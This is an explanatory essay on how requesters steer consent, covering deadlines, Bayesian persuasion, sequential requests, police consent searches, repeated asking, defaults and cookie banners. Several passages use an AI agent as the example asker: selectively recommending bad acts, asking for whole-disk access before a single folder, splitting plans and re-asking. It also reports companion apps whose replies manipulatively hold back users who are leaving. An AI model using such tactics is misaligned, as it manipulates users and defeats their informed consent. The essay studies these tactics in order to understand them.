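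Sugden concludes that firms gain from deadlines mainly because deadlines stop customers comparing offers. In the experiment he reported with Wang and Zizzo in *Take it or leave it* (2019), participants had to buy an item from a fixed budget and could keep whatever they didn't spend. In each of thirty rounds they saw six prices, one after another. In half the rounds, one of the first three prices was available only until the next one appeared. Giving participants 12 seconds instead of four raised the probability that they accepted this offer by 13 per cent, according to the University of East Anglia. If the deadline had worked by making people panic, they should have accepted more often when they had less time.

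In earlier experiments reviewed by Sugden and colleagues, buyers accepted time-limited offers too readily in one study and rejected them too readily in another. In a third, people who could punish whoever had set a deadline often did so, even after accepting the offer. All of these deadlines were real, and the stakes were small sums of money. A patient who hears that the surgeon's only free slot is on Thursday also has to decide whether that is true.

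There is some evidence on whether real consent changes when the asker decides what to leave out. *Strategies for Increasing Recruitment to Randomised Controlled Trials* describes a 1986 study by Simes of patients considering a cancer trial. Of the patients who received total disclosure, 82% consented, compared with 93% of those whose doctor chose what to tell them. The review reports this as no difference, but the confidence interval runs from a 7% relative decrease to a 38% relative increase, so the study doesn't rule out a substantial effect of the doctors' discretion. The patients' stated willingness to take part differed by 23 points, about twice the gap in actual consent.

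### How to steer a perfect reasoner

Someone who always asked for the baseline risk, checked every deadline and looked for alternatives would resist most of these tactics, but could still be steered. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) prove that an asker can often steer a respondent who makes no mistakes, knows what the asker wants and knows exactly how the asker decides what to reveal. Their example, whose numbers also work for requests for consent, is a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and must report its full result to a judge.

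Suppose an AI agent proposes 100 acts, of which 30 would be good for the user and 70 would be bad. A good act adds 1 point to her score, a bad act subtracts 1, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. She can't tell which acts are good, so she agrees whenever the chance that an act is good is at least half. The agent's developer wants her to agree as often as possible. Before the agent proposes any act, the developer fixes a rule for which acts it will recommend, and the user knows the rule.

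If the agent reveals nothing, the user gives each act a 30% chance of being good and refuses all of them. If it reveals everything, she approves the 30 good acts and gains 30 points. The developer can do better than either by having the agent recommend every good act and 3/7 of the bad ones. Since 3/7 of 70 is 30, the agent recommends 60 acts, of which 30 are good. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a recommended act is good is

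(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough for her to agree, so she approves 60 of the 100 acts, 30 of which are bad. (If she would refuse at exactly 50%, the developer can have the agent recommend 29 bad acts instead of 30 and still get 59 approvals.) No rule can get more than 60 approvals, because at least half of the acts she approves must be good, and there are only 30 good acts.

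She gains 30 points from the good acts and loses 30 from the bad ones, so she ends up with 0, the same as if the agent had told her nothing. With full disclosure she would have gained 0.3 points per act. Yet she has no reason to regret any particular answer, because each recommended act had an even chance of being good, and refusing them all would also have left her with 0.

The user's average belief is still correct, so the developer hasn't made her too optimistic. She gives 60% of the acts a 50% chance of being good and the other 40% no chance, which averages out at 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that rational updating fixes only this average. The developer can choose how her beliefs are spread around it, and does so to the developer's advantage. When the user refuses, she is certain that the act is bad. When she agrees, she is only just willing to, because any further confidence would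 gain the developer nothing.

An asker who would get a yes anyway doesn't need to do any of this. If 60 of the 100 acts were good, the user would approve all 100 without any information and gain 20 points. Full disclosure would raise her gain to 60 points but reduce the developer's approvals from 100 to 60, so the developer would do best to disclose nothing.

### Insisting on better odds

The user in the original example can respond by committing in advance to a stricter standard, agreeing only when an act has at least a 90% chance of being good. The developer can then get at most 30 / 0.9, or about 33.3, yeses per 100 acts, by having the agent recommend all 30 good acts and about 3.3 of the bad ones (1 in 21). The user gains about 26.7 points, or 0.267 per act, which is nearly as much as under full disclosure.

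| Per 100 proposed acts | Acts approved | Bad acts approved | User's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Developer's best rule, user agrees at 50% | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Developer's best rule, user agrees at 90% | 33.3 | 3.3 | 26.7 |

If she agrees only when the chance of a good act is at least *t* (where *t* is between 0.5 and 1), the developer gets a yes rate of 0.3 / *t* and she gains 0.3 × (2 − 1/*t*) per act. Her gain rises quickly at first, reaching 0.1 per act at *t* = 0.6 and 0.2 at *t* = 0.75.

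She has to be able to keep the commitment, which is hard because it requires her to refuse acts that are worth accepting. For example, accepting an act with a 60% chance of being good would gain her 0.2 points on average. If the developer thinks she will accept such acts anyway, the threshold has no effect, and the agent can go back to recommending acts with even odds. Software that refuses on her behalf or a reputation for turning down weak recommendations could make the threshold believable.

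*Information Bargaining* (2025) studies a version of this in which the two sides deal with each other repeatedly and the respondent commits first. She might announce that she will ignore the asker unless its reporting rule gives her at least as much as it gives the asker. If the developer in the example gets 1 point for each yes, only full disclosure meets this demand, because every bad act she approves adds a point to the developer's total and takes one from hers. In this setting, she can also refuse temporarily to show the asker that its current rule isn't good enough.

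A high threshold can also be a mistake when the agent, unlike the one in the example, doesn't know for certain which acts are good. If the best available evidence never makes anyone more than 85% sure that an act is good, a user who insists on 90% will refuse everything, including acts that would have gained her 0.7 points on average.

Some respondents have a higher threshold for agreeing without committing to anything. Robertson extends the prosecutor example to a loss-averse judge, who minds convicting an innocent person more than she values a correct verdict, and finds that persuasion becomes less effective. In the consent example, a user who weighs a bad act 2.25 times as heavily as a good one would agree only if the act had at least a 69% chance of being good. This would cut the highest yes rate the developer could achieve from 60% to 43%.

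Robertson also shows that the result depends on the prosecutor knowing exactly how loss-averse the judge is. An asker who doesn't know its respondents' thresholds may have to reveal more. Suppose half of the agent's users agree at 50% and half only at 90%, and the developer can't tell them apart. A rule designed for the lenient users gets a yes from them on 60% of acts and from the strict users on none, which averages 30%. A rule designed for the strict users gets a yes from everyone on 33.3% of acts, so the developer does better with that rule, and the presence of strict users protects the lenient ones. This protection disappears if the developer can learn each user's threshold from her past answers and tailor the rule to her.

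### Competing informants

A second informant can help if it wants the opposite answer. Suppose a rival company also knows which acts are good, wants the user to refuse, and can add its own evidence after seeing the agent's recommendations. The agent recommends 60 acts, 30 good and 30 bad. The rival proves that one of the good acts is good and says nothing about the other 59. Of those, 29 are good and 30 are bad, so the user refuses them all, and the developer gets one yes instead of 60.

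The rival isn't acting for the user's benefit, and she has lost the chance to approve 29 good acts. But the developer can anticipate this. Recommendations that are only just good enough are easy to undermine, so the developer does best to reveal everything, which leaves the rival nothing to add. The user then approves the 30 good acts and gains her full 30 points.

This works only if the rival is as well informed as the agent and the user understands how both of them report. A second informant that also profits when the user says yes doesn't help. For instance, a patient who asks another surgeon at the same private clinic may hear the same selection of facts, because neither surgeon gains by adding to it.

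### When the asker can't commit or nobody knows the rule

The example works only if the developer sticks to the rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to settings where the asker is bound to do so. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Researchers must register the design of a drug trial before they enrol anyone, so they can't quietly change it once they see the results.

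Without a way to make a binding promise, the developer will be tempted to have the agent recommend the remaining 40 bad acts too. If the user realises this, she learns nothing from a recommendation and goes back to refusing everything. The developer then loses all 60 yeses, but the user is no worse off, because the old rule was worth 0 to her. The asker is therefore the one who gains from being able to make a binding promise. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) examines a substitute, in which an asker who can't commit to a disclosure rule signs enforceable contracts to pay money, and the payments give it a reason to disclose.

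If the user doesn't realise the rule has changed, she is much worse off. She still believes each recommended act has an even chance of being good, so she approves all 100 and loses 40 points.

Hard evidence protects the respondent only if she knows how the asker collected it. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that letting the asker hide test results doesn't change the outcome if it can't fake them and the respondent knows which test it ran, because she can treat silence as a failed test. But *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) constructs cases in which an asker that can run a test several times and show only a pass does as well as one with a binding rule.

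In the running example, the asker could use a test that every good act passes and that a bad act passes 24.4% of the time. With two attempts, a bad act has a 3/7 chance of passing at least once. If the user knows about both attempts, they correctly judge that an act with a pass is as likely to be good as bad, and the developer gets its 60 yeses. If the asker secretly makes ten attempts, 94% of the bad acts pass at least once. The user then sees a genuine pass for about 96 of the 100 acts, approves those acts and loses about 36 points.

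In a 2019 review of this research, Kamenica explicitly states the theory's assumption that people "understand how information is generated". A judge may come close to this understanding after years of watching prosecutors. A patient having her first operation probably doesn't, and neither does someone who has used an AI agent for a week and has never seen the proposals it didn't recommend.

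## How do timing, repetition and social pressure change the answer?

An asker can change the answer to a request without changing its words or figures. The answer can depend on what the asker requested earlier, whether the respondent has to refuse face to face, what she is doing when asked, and how often the request is repeated. Most research on wording has the weakness of relying on imaginary choices. Several of the classic studies avoid this by putting real requests to people who didn't know they were in an experiment, but they are limited because the requests were usually for favours.

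### A small request first, or a large one

In 1966 the psychologists Freedman and Fraser reported that people were more likely to agree to a large request after agreeing to a small one. They telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through their cupboards to list the household products. Among women who heard only this request, 22% agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier. In another group, who had agreed to answer the questions but were never asked them, 33% agreed to the visit.

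People who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one, an effect psychologists call the foot-in-the-door technique. In one experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked people to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. Only 17% of those who hadn't been asked for anything before agreed, compared with 76% of those who had already accepted a tiny sign about safe driving. Nearly half agreed even when the earlier request had been to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant a small favour start to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

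Starting with a large request can also make people more likely to agree to a smaller one. In 1975 Cialdini and colleagues asked students at Arizona State University to take a group of young delinquents to the zoo for two hours, and 17% agreed. They first asked other students to work unpaid at a detention centre for two hours a week over two years. Everyone refused, but 50% then agreed to the zoo trip. Cialdini argues that this "door-in-the-face" technique works because the asker seems to have made a concession by asking for less, so the respondent feels obliged to make one in return. Of the students who only heard about the larger commitment before the zoo request, 25% agreed, so the contrast between the requests explains little of the effect by itself. In another experiment, the technique failed when a different person made the second request.

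The asker may lose nothing by making the concession. An AI agent that needs one folder could ask for access to the whole disk, wait for the refusal, and then ask for the folder.

A team led by Oliver Genschow put the zoo study's questions to 410 people on the University of Cologne campus for *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (2021). In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Genschow reports almost exactly the original pattern.

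Across many studies, however, both techniques have much smaller effects than these experiments suggest. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a 1984 meta-analysis, found correlations with compliance of 0.17 for the foot in the door and 0.15 for the door in the face, even under the best conditions. If half of all people agree overall, a correlation of 0.15 means that about 57% agree when the technique is used and 43% when it isn't. The original zoo result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35.

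The measured effect of the door in the face also depends on whether researchers count promises or actions. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012) found a correlation of 0.13 with saying yes, but only 0.05 with doing what was asked, and the second was not statistically significant. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025), which covered more studies, found 0.14 and 0.08, both statistically significant. A charity needs people to send the money they promise, but someone seeking consent may need only a yes, so the correlation with saying yes is probably the relevant one here.

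The techniques may not work outside good causes. The 1984 analysis found that both need a request with some social benefit, and a website would struggle to claim one for tracking cookies. A small first step may also fail or backfire. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* notes that studies haven't consistently replicated the effect of a small first act, and contrasts it with "slacktivism", in which a token gesture such as liking a post replaces further action.

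The 1984 analysis also found that the door in the face worked only when the second request came soon after the first, whereas the effect of the foot in the door didn't depend on the delay. A cooling-off period might therefore help a respondent who feels she owes a concession, but do less for one who has begun to think of herself as helpful.

### Handing over an unlocked phone

Police in the United States can search a car without a warrant or any suspicion if the driver agrees, and most drivers do. The digital-rights group EFF cites figures from Illinois traffic stops between 2015 and 2018, in which about 85% of white drivers and 88% of minority drivers consented.

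The leading case on whether this kind of yes counts is *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (US Supreme Court, 1973). An officer in California stopped a car with a burnt-out headlight and asked one of the men inside whether he could search it. The man said "Sure, go ahead", and the officer found stolen cheques under a seat. The Court held that consent must be voluntary, which depends on all the circumstances, but that the police don't have to tell people they may refuse. *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024) summarises the voluntariness test as whether a reasonable person would have felt free to refuse.

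To apply that test, a judge has to imagine being asked. Sommers and Bohns had already tested how well people do this in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019). They asked people in a laboratory to unlock their phones and hand them to an experimenter, who would search the phones while the owners waited in another room. In the first study, 100 of 103 people handed over their phones. When Sommers and Bohns described the same situation to a separate group and asked whether a reasonable person would agree, 86% predicted a refusal, according to Criminal Legal News' *It’s Time to Reconsider Consent Searches*.

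People who faced the real request also reported feeling less free to refuse than the forecasters imagined they would. Their reports matter because a high rate of compliance doesn't by itself show pressure. Some of the 100 who agreed may have had nothing embarrassing on their phones, or may have trusted a university researcher. But only three people refused, so a yes is weak evidence that someone didn't mind. If 20 of the 103 would have preferred to keep their phones, at least 17 of those 20 handed them over anyway.

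The 2019 forecasters predicted what a reasonable person would do, and they might have thought such a person would be more cautious than they were. In the 2024 experiments, researchers addressed this by asking forecasters what they themselves would do. Only 27% said they would let an experimenter read their phone's search history, but 92% of people who were actually asked allowed it. The gap also appeared for bag searches, in a more representative sample, and when the researchers paid forecasters for accurate predictions.

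Like the forecasters, a judge deciding whether consent was voluntary is calmly imagining a request that someone else had to answer on the spot. If judges make the same mistake, they will tend to overestimate how free suspects felt. Sommers and Bohns didn't test judges, and their requests came from an experimenter rather than a police officer, though an officer at the roadside presumably exerts more pressure.

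Requiring police to tell people that they can refuse a search may have little effect on how many consent. Justice Thurgood Marshall, in a dissent that EFF quotes, warned that without this requirement, requests for searches would become "a charade of asking for consent". But when the experimenter in the second 2019 study told participants they could refuse, compliance didn't fall significantly, and they felt no freer. Only 106 participants faced the request, so the study can't rule out a fall of several percentage points. Its result agrees with earlier observational studies, which found little change in consent rates after police began telling motorists about their right to refuse.

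Sommers and Bohns argue that people comply for social reasons, not because they lack information. Someone can know that she is allowed to refuse and still think refusing is rude, or worry that it will look like an accusation. Two later experiments support this explanation. In *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer*, people felt freer to decide when the asker gave them specific words for refusing than when the asker only told them they could refuse. The researchers note that this finding concerns how free people feel, and doesn't necessarily mean that more of them refuse.

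### Reasons that explain nothing

People who complied in the later search experiments also reported acting more mindlessly than forecasters expected. In the best-known study of mindless compliance, published by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz in 1978, an experimenter asked to go ahead of people about to use a photocopier. *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use* gives the results for a request to copy five pages. 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 94% when the experimenter added "because I'm in a rush", and 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing.

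The experiment doesn't support the popular conclusion that the word "because" has a special power. When the experimenter had twenty pages to copy instead of five, the empty reason made no difference. About 24% of people agreed with or without it, compared with 42% of those who heard the real reason. People seem to have paid more attention when the favour was bigger. The five-page groups also had only about fifteen people each, so the difference between 60% and 93% amounts to five people.

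Later tests make the effect look weaker still. Folkes repeated the study in 1985 and found that people did distinguish between reasons even for small favours, and were less willing to help when the asker could have avoided the problem. In the SMS study, which used text messages to ask young people to wear an activity monitor, including a reason produced no detectable increase in wearing time. An asker probably can't get consent to anything important by attaching a meaningless reason. The worry is greater for requests that look trivial but aren't, because people may give them only the brief attention they would give a request to copy five pages.

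### The moment of asking

A busy respondent has less attention to give. Jenkins and colleagues found in 2016 that computer users were much more likely to disregard security messages that interrupted a task than messages that arrived between tasks. A company can therefore wait for a pause if it wants people to read a message, or interrupt them if it wants them to click it away.

Pain changes what people want as well as how carefully they think. In 1984 Christensen-Szalanski reported that women tended to prefer to avoid anaesthesia in childbirth when asked a month before the birth or in early labour. In active labour they cared more about avoiding pain, and a month after the birth their preferences had shifted back. So an anaesthetist could get a different answer by choosing when to ask. The calm answer may not be the right one, because calm people are often bad at predicting strong feelings.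 Van Boven and colleagues found that people overestimated how willing they would be to dance on stage when the performance was still some way off, but predicted better when they had just watched a frightening film.

*Mindlessly Polite* describes earlier research in which a rapid swing between contrasting emotions, such as from fear to relief, impaired some kinds of thinking and made people easier to influence. Someone who narrowly avoids a car accident goes through this swing, and so might a driver who expects a fine and gets a warning.

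In *Ohio v. Robinette* (1996), a deputy stopped a man for speeding, gave him a warning and returned his licence. Before the man could leave, the deputy asked whether he was carrying anything illegal and then asked to search the car. The US Supreme Court held that the deputy did not have to tell the man he was free to go before asking for the search.

Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, also appeal to users who are leaving to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports an experiment in which the language model GPT-4o played the user on six popular apps and said goodbye after four exchanges. The researchers then classified the app's reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used a manipulative tactic, from suggesting that the user was leaving too soon to describing the companion as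 physically holding the user back. Rates ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye message. The companion's reply depended on the participant's group, and participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

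| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent (average) | Further time (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Says it needs her and begs her to stay | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Says she is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Grabs her arm and says she isn't going | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Says it has one more thing to tell her | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

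The researchers' analysis suggests that people stayed out of curiosity after the "one more thing" reply and out of anger across all five tactics. They found no role for guilt or enjoyment. They also read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they were polite about it. One participant, told that she couldn't go, offered to talk again after eight that evening.

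Some of the difference in the table may reflect ordinary conversation. "Have a peaceful day" needs no reply, while a companion that says it has one more thing to tell you invites one. Comparing the tactics with a neutral question would have separated the effect of the emotional appeal from the effect of being invited to answer. The participants also said goodbye because they were instructed to, so many may not have been in a hurry. Staying to chat isn't consent to anything, but the study is still useful here because saying goodbye is a decision, and these replies got people to reconsider it.

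De Freitas and colleagues found in a final experiment that the same tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app. A company that measured only conversation length would miss these effects.

### Asking again

Suppose a respondent has a 20% chance of agreeing to a request. If the asker repeats it five times and each answer is independent of the others, the chance that she refuses every time is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%. So the chance of at least one yes is 67%. In general, if the chance of a yes is *p* and the asker makes *n* requests, it is

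1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The respondent is no more willing at the end than at the beginning. The asker is more likely to get permission because it stops at the first yes but treats each no as temporary. If it took the majority of her five answers instead, it would get permission only 6% of the time. This is like running a test repeatedly and showing only a pass, as the asker in the previous section does.

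Real answers aren't independent, because someone with a strong objection today will usually have it tomorrow. The following table compares three groups in which 20% of people agree the first time. In the first group, everyone has a 20% chance of agreeing each time. In the second, half the people never agree and the other half have a 40% chance each time. In the third, a fifth of people always agree and the rest never do.

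| Times asked | Everyone has a 20% chance | Half never agree | Minds fully made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 39% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% | 20% |

Repetition therefore works on people who are undecided or answering carelessly, but not on people with settled views. It also adds more bad approvals than good ones. Suppose a user approves 90% of the acts she wants and 20% of those she doesn't. Asking up to five times raises her approval of wanted acts by at most 10 percentage points, but if her answers are independent, it raises her approval of unwanted acts by 47.

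Repeated requests could also change the respondent's chance of agreeing. If each request annoyed her, so that the chance fell from 20% to 15%, 10%, 5% and finally zero, the chance of getting a yes within five requests would be 42%. If she grew tired of refusing, so that the chance started at 20% and rose by 10 percentage points each time, it would be 93%.

Habituation, a decline in attention to a repeated prompt, can have a similar effect without wearing anyone down. Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings and found that activity in regions that process images dropped sharply by the second viewing. People who have stopped reading a prompt will give their usual answer, which for most software prompts is yes, because it lets them get on with their work.

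In the largest experiment on this, *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, in twelve versions that varied features such as the politeness of the request and the text on the buttons. Polite versions got fewer yeses, contrary to what research on face-to-face requests would suggest, and so did versions whose buttons made it clear that the decision was voluntary. People were more likely to accept the more the dialog looked like a licence agreement, the long legal text they have to accept before installing software.

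Böhme and Köpsell conclude that years of licence agreements, which offer no real choice, have trained people to accept anything that resembles one. A polite request doesn't look like a licence agreement, so people are less likely to accept it automatically. They used how long people took to answer, and whether they consulted the online help, to distinguish considered answers from automatic ones. The data suggest that politeness makes people slightly more willing, but that the stronger effect of habit hides this.

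They inferred the habit from these patterns and did not observe it forming. A simpler explanation may account for part of the result: some people thought they had to accept until the wording made it clear they didn't. Either way, the wording that got fewer yeses was probably better.

Telling people they could refuse seems to have mattered more on these screens than in the laboratory where Sommers and Bohns asked for phones, possibly because nobody is there to be offended when a person closes a dialog. Once she knows she can refuse, little stops her. This explanation is only a guess, because the two studies differ in many other ways.

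Habituation also lets an asker benefit from prompts it didn't write. According to Holz, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, over 60% of popular websites in Europe showed cookie notices soon after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, and users quickly grew tired of them. Even a website that asks only once, about something important, is asking people who have dismissed hundreds of other notices. Approval prompts from AI agents may have the same problem.

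### Splitting a plan into steps

An asker can also split up a plan that the respondent would refuse as a whole and get consent to one part at a time. This can work even on someone who thinks carefully about every answer.

Suppose a firm offers to move a shop's records to a new computer system in five stages, each costing the owner $3,000. The finished system is worth $10,000 to her, and an unfinished one is worth nothing. If the firm asks her to approve the whole plan, she should refuse, because she would pay $15,000 for something worth $10,000. But suppose the firm mentions only the first two stages, and she pays for them before it reveals the other three. She should then agree to continue, because she would pay another $9,000 for a system worth $10,000. She would lose $5,000 overall by finishing, compared with $6,000 by stopping.

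So she can end up with a plan she would have rejected, even if the money she has already spent doesn't sway her. The firm only has to keep her from seeing the total until she has paid for the second stage. Cialdini and colleagues studied a similar technique called low-balling, in which the asker gets agreement first and reveals the full terms afterwards. In one experiment, some students were asked to take part in a study before learning that it began at seven in the morning, and more of them agreed than students who heard the time first. These students had not yet spent anything, so the technique seems to rely on people's reluctance to go back on an agreement.

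In other plans, the harm comes from combining steps that are each acceptable. A user might reasonably let an agent read her client list, write a summary and email a supplier, but object strongly to it sending the supplier a summary of her client list. No single request describes that outcome, so she could miss it even if she read every prompt carefully. The students who failed to add up Tversky and Kahneman's gambles had the same difficulty.

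Splitting a request into steps also has a drawback for the asker, because each step is another chance to refuse. If a respondent has an independent 90% chance of approving each of five steps, she approves all five only 59% of the time. If the whole plan would have a 20% chance of approval when presented at once, splitting it into five steps improves the odds only if each step has a chance above about 72.5%, since 0.725^5 is about 0.2. At 70% per step, the firm's chance of getting all five approved would be about 17%, slightly worse than if it had asked about everything at once.

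But an asker that splits a plan into steps can also repeat each question. If each step has a 70% chance of a yes, asking up to twice raises the chance of getting past that step to 91%. The chance of getting past all five steps is then 62%, about three times the chance of a yes to the whole plan.

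## How do defaults and screen layout change the answer, and what does the law accept?

The default is what happens when a respondent ignores a request, and the asker usually chooses it. Someone who skips the box on a form that reads "If you want to be an organ donor, please tick here" does not become a donor. The same person would become one if the form read "If you don't want to be an organ donor, please tick here".

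People tend to keep the default, and psychologists have three main explanations. The simplest is that keeping the default takes no effort. People may also read the default as advice from whoever set it, in which case it should have less influence on someone who distrusts that person. Or they may judge the alternatives against the default, so that giving it up feels like a loss.

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 comparisons with 73,675 participants. In yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who chose it by about 27 percentage points on average. The overall effect, 0.68 standard deviations, was about twice the effect Kühberger found for gain and loss wording. But results varied widely. Forty-six comparisons showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect, and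 in two the default made people less likely to choose the option.

To see why, two trained raters judged how strongly each study's design was likely to bring each of the three explanations into play. Defaults had larger effects when they seemed to carry advice or to represent the status quo, but the ease of keeping the default made no difference. This is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because few of the experiments deliberately varied how hard it was to switch. Governments do vary it, as Chile did with organ donation. Chileans who didn't want to be donors could once tick a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later needed a notarised statement.

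Published averages can also mislead if researchers don't publish failed experiments. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) describes a reanalysis of research on nudges, a broad group of design changes that includes defaults. After a correction for unpublished results, the average effect was about zero. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for the same problem in default studies and found that, if anything, large effects were missing, though they warn that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. Replication Index adds that an average over very different interventions doesn't reveal the effect of any particular one, which seems true of defaults too.

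### From a recorded yes to a donated organ

In a 2003 study of organ donation, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. When the state treated newcomers as non-donors by default, unless they changed their status, 42% chose to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to be a donor. Switching took one click, so effort explains little of this difference.

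A third group had no default and had to choose, and 79% chose to donate. The opt-out default, which got more yeses, came closer to that figure, so the opt-in form was probably the more misleading one here. But a forced choice is an imperfect record of what people want. When Virginia required residents to choose, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In the four where people had to opt in, an average of about 15% had agreed to donate. In the seven where they had to opt out, about 98% counted as having agreed. The consent rate in the opt-out countries was more than six times as high, but it included everyone who had never thought about the matter. After adjusting for differences such as religion and transplant facilities, they estimated that an opt-out default raised actual donation by only 16%, from 14.1 to 16.4 donors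 per million people.

People who leave a box ticked may not follow through. In an experiment by Moseley and Stoker with British adults who weren't yet organ donors, more people visited the official registration site when the box for visiting it was already ticked, but fewer than 1% of all participants completed a registration. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2019), a review that describes this experiment, nonetheless concludes that donation and transplant rates are higher under opt-out systems. Most of its evidence on real donations came from comparing countries, or from comparing one country before and after it changed its law.

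Both methods can mistake the effects of other causes for the effect of the default. Countries with opt-out laws may have better transplant services, and donation may have been rising anyway. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024) followed Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales over time in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*. They found that the odds of donation rose by about 2.7% a year whatever the law. At that rate the odds grow by about 30% in ten years, so a simple comparison across a decade would make a law with no effect look successful. After allowing for the trend, their best estimate was that the switch to opt-out lowered the odds of donation by 1.7%, with a plausible range from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise. That range excludes the 16% increase that Johnson and Goldstein reported.

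*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six countries that switched to opt-out organ donation with 18 that kept an opt-in system. Donation after death rose by 7% on average, which could easily be chance. Argentina and Wales each gained about five donors per million people, while England lost about three. Donation by living people, who can give a kidney, fell by 29%. The researchers' surveys and experiments suggest that people under an opt-out system think the organ shortage has been solved. The size of the fall in living donation is very uncertain, and three of the six countries switched during the Covid-19 pandemic, which disrupted transplants everywhere.

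One reason for these disappointing results is that doctors usually still ask the family. In the Netherlands, which switched in 2020, every adult could register a yes or a no, or leave the decision to someone else, and anyone who didn't respond was registered by default as having "no objection". According to *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026), 34% of people now have a yes on record, 31% a no and 24% "no objection", with the rest leaving it to others. Families generally agreed to donation when their relative had registered a yes, but refused more than half the time when the relative was registered as having "no objection".

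The Dutch figures also show how a consent rate can change because doctors ask a different group of families. Among families whom doctors approached, consent rose from 42% in 2019 to 56% in 2025. But doctors had stopped approaching many families of people who had registered a refusal, and the share of potential donors with a registered refusal had risen from 16% in 2017 to 39% in 2025. Among all potential donors, consent was 33.8% before the 2020 switch and 35.8% after it, a difference that could be due to chance. In England, which also switched that year, consent fell slightly.

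### Cookie banners

Once a visitor clicks "agree" on a cookie banner, or fails to untick a box, the website can start tracking her without consulting anyone else, so a change in the recorded answer has an immediate effect.

In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Holz and colleagues tested different cookie notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website in 2019. People were more likely to respond to a notice at the lower left of the screen, and more likely to accept tracking when they had two buttons than when they had to allow each type of cookie separately. Highlighting or preselecting options had a large effect on what people chose. The researchers estimated that if websites left every box unticked and asked about each purpose separately, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would agree to third-party cookies.

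A year later, Nouwens and colleagues published a smaller field experiment, *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, in which 40 people saw the researchers' pop-ups while browsing. Removing the "reject all" button from the pop-up's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Showing more detailed choices on that page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. Whether the pop-up blocked the website or sat at its edge made no difference.

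Many studies of this kind are small, and their participants arrive with a habit of clicking "accept", according to a 2022 survey cited in *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025). The habit turned out to matter a great deal in two preregistered experiments by Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021), which they report in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*. (A dark pattern is a design that steers people towards a choice against their own interests. The researchers call a design that steers people towards privacy a bright pattern.)

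In the first experiment, 228 people in the UK believed that they were giving first impressions of eight news websites. Each site opened with a cookie banner offering "Agree" and "Do Not Agree". The researchers varied three features, which together gave eight combinations, one for each site:

- "Agree" was already selected, or nothing was.
- "Agree" was blue, or both options looked alike.
- "Do Not Agree" was visible at once, or people had to click "Manage options" to find it.

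The banners mentioned no benefit from agreeing, and people saw the website whichever option they chose. The second experiment, with 255 new participants, reversed all three features to favour refusal.

| | Features favour agreeing | Features favour refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were "Agree" | 93.8% | 53.2% |
| People who varied their answer between sites | 4.0% | 36.1% |
| Effect of preselecting the favoured option | None detected | Doubled the odds of refusing |
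| Effect of colouring the favoured option | None detected | None detected |
| Effect of hiding the other option | None detected | Raised the odds of refusing about 2.5 times |

Doubling the odds would take someone with a 40% chance of refusing to a 57% chance.

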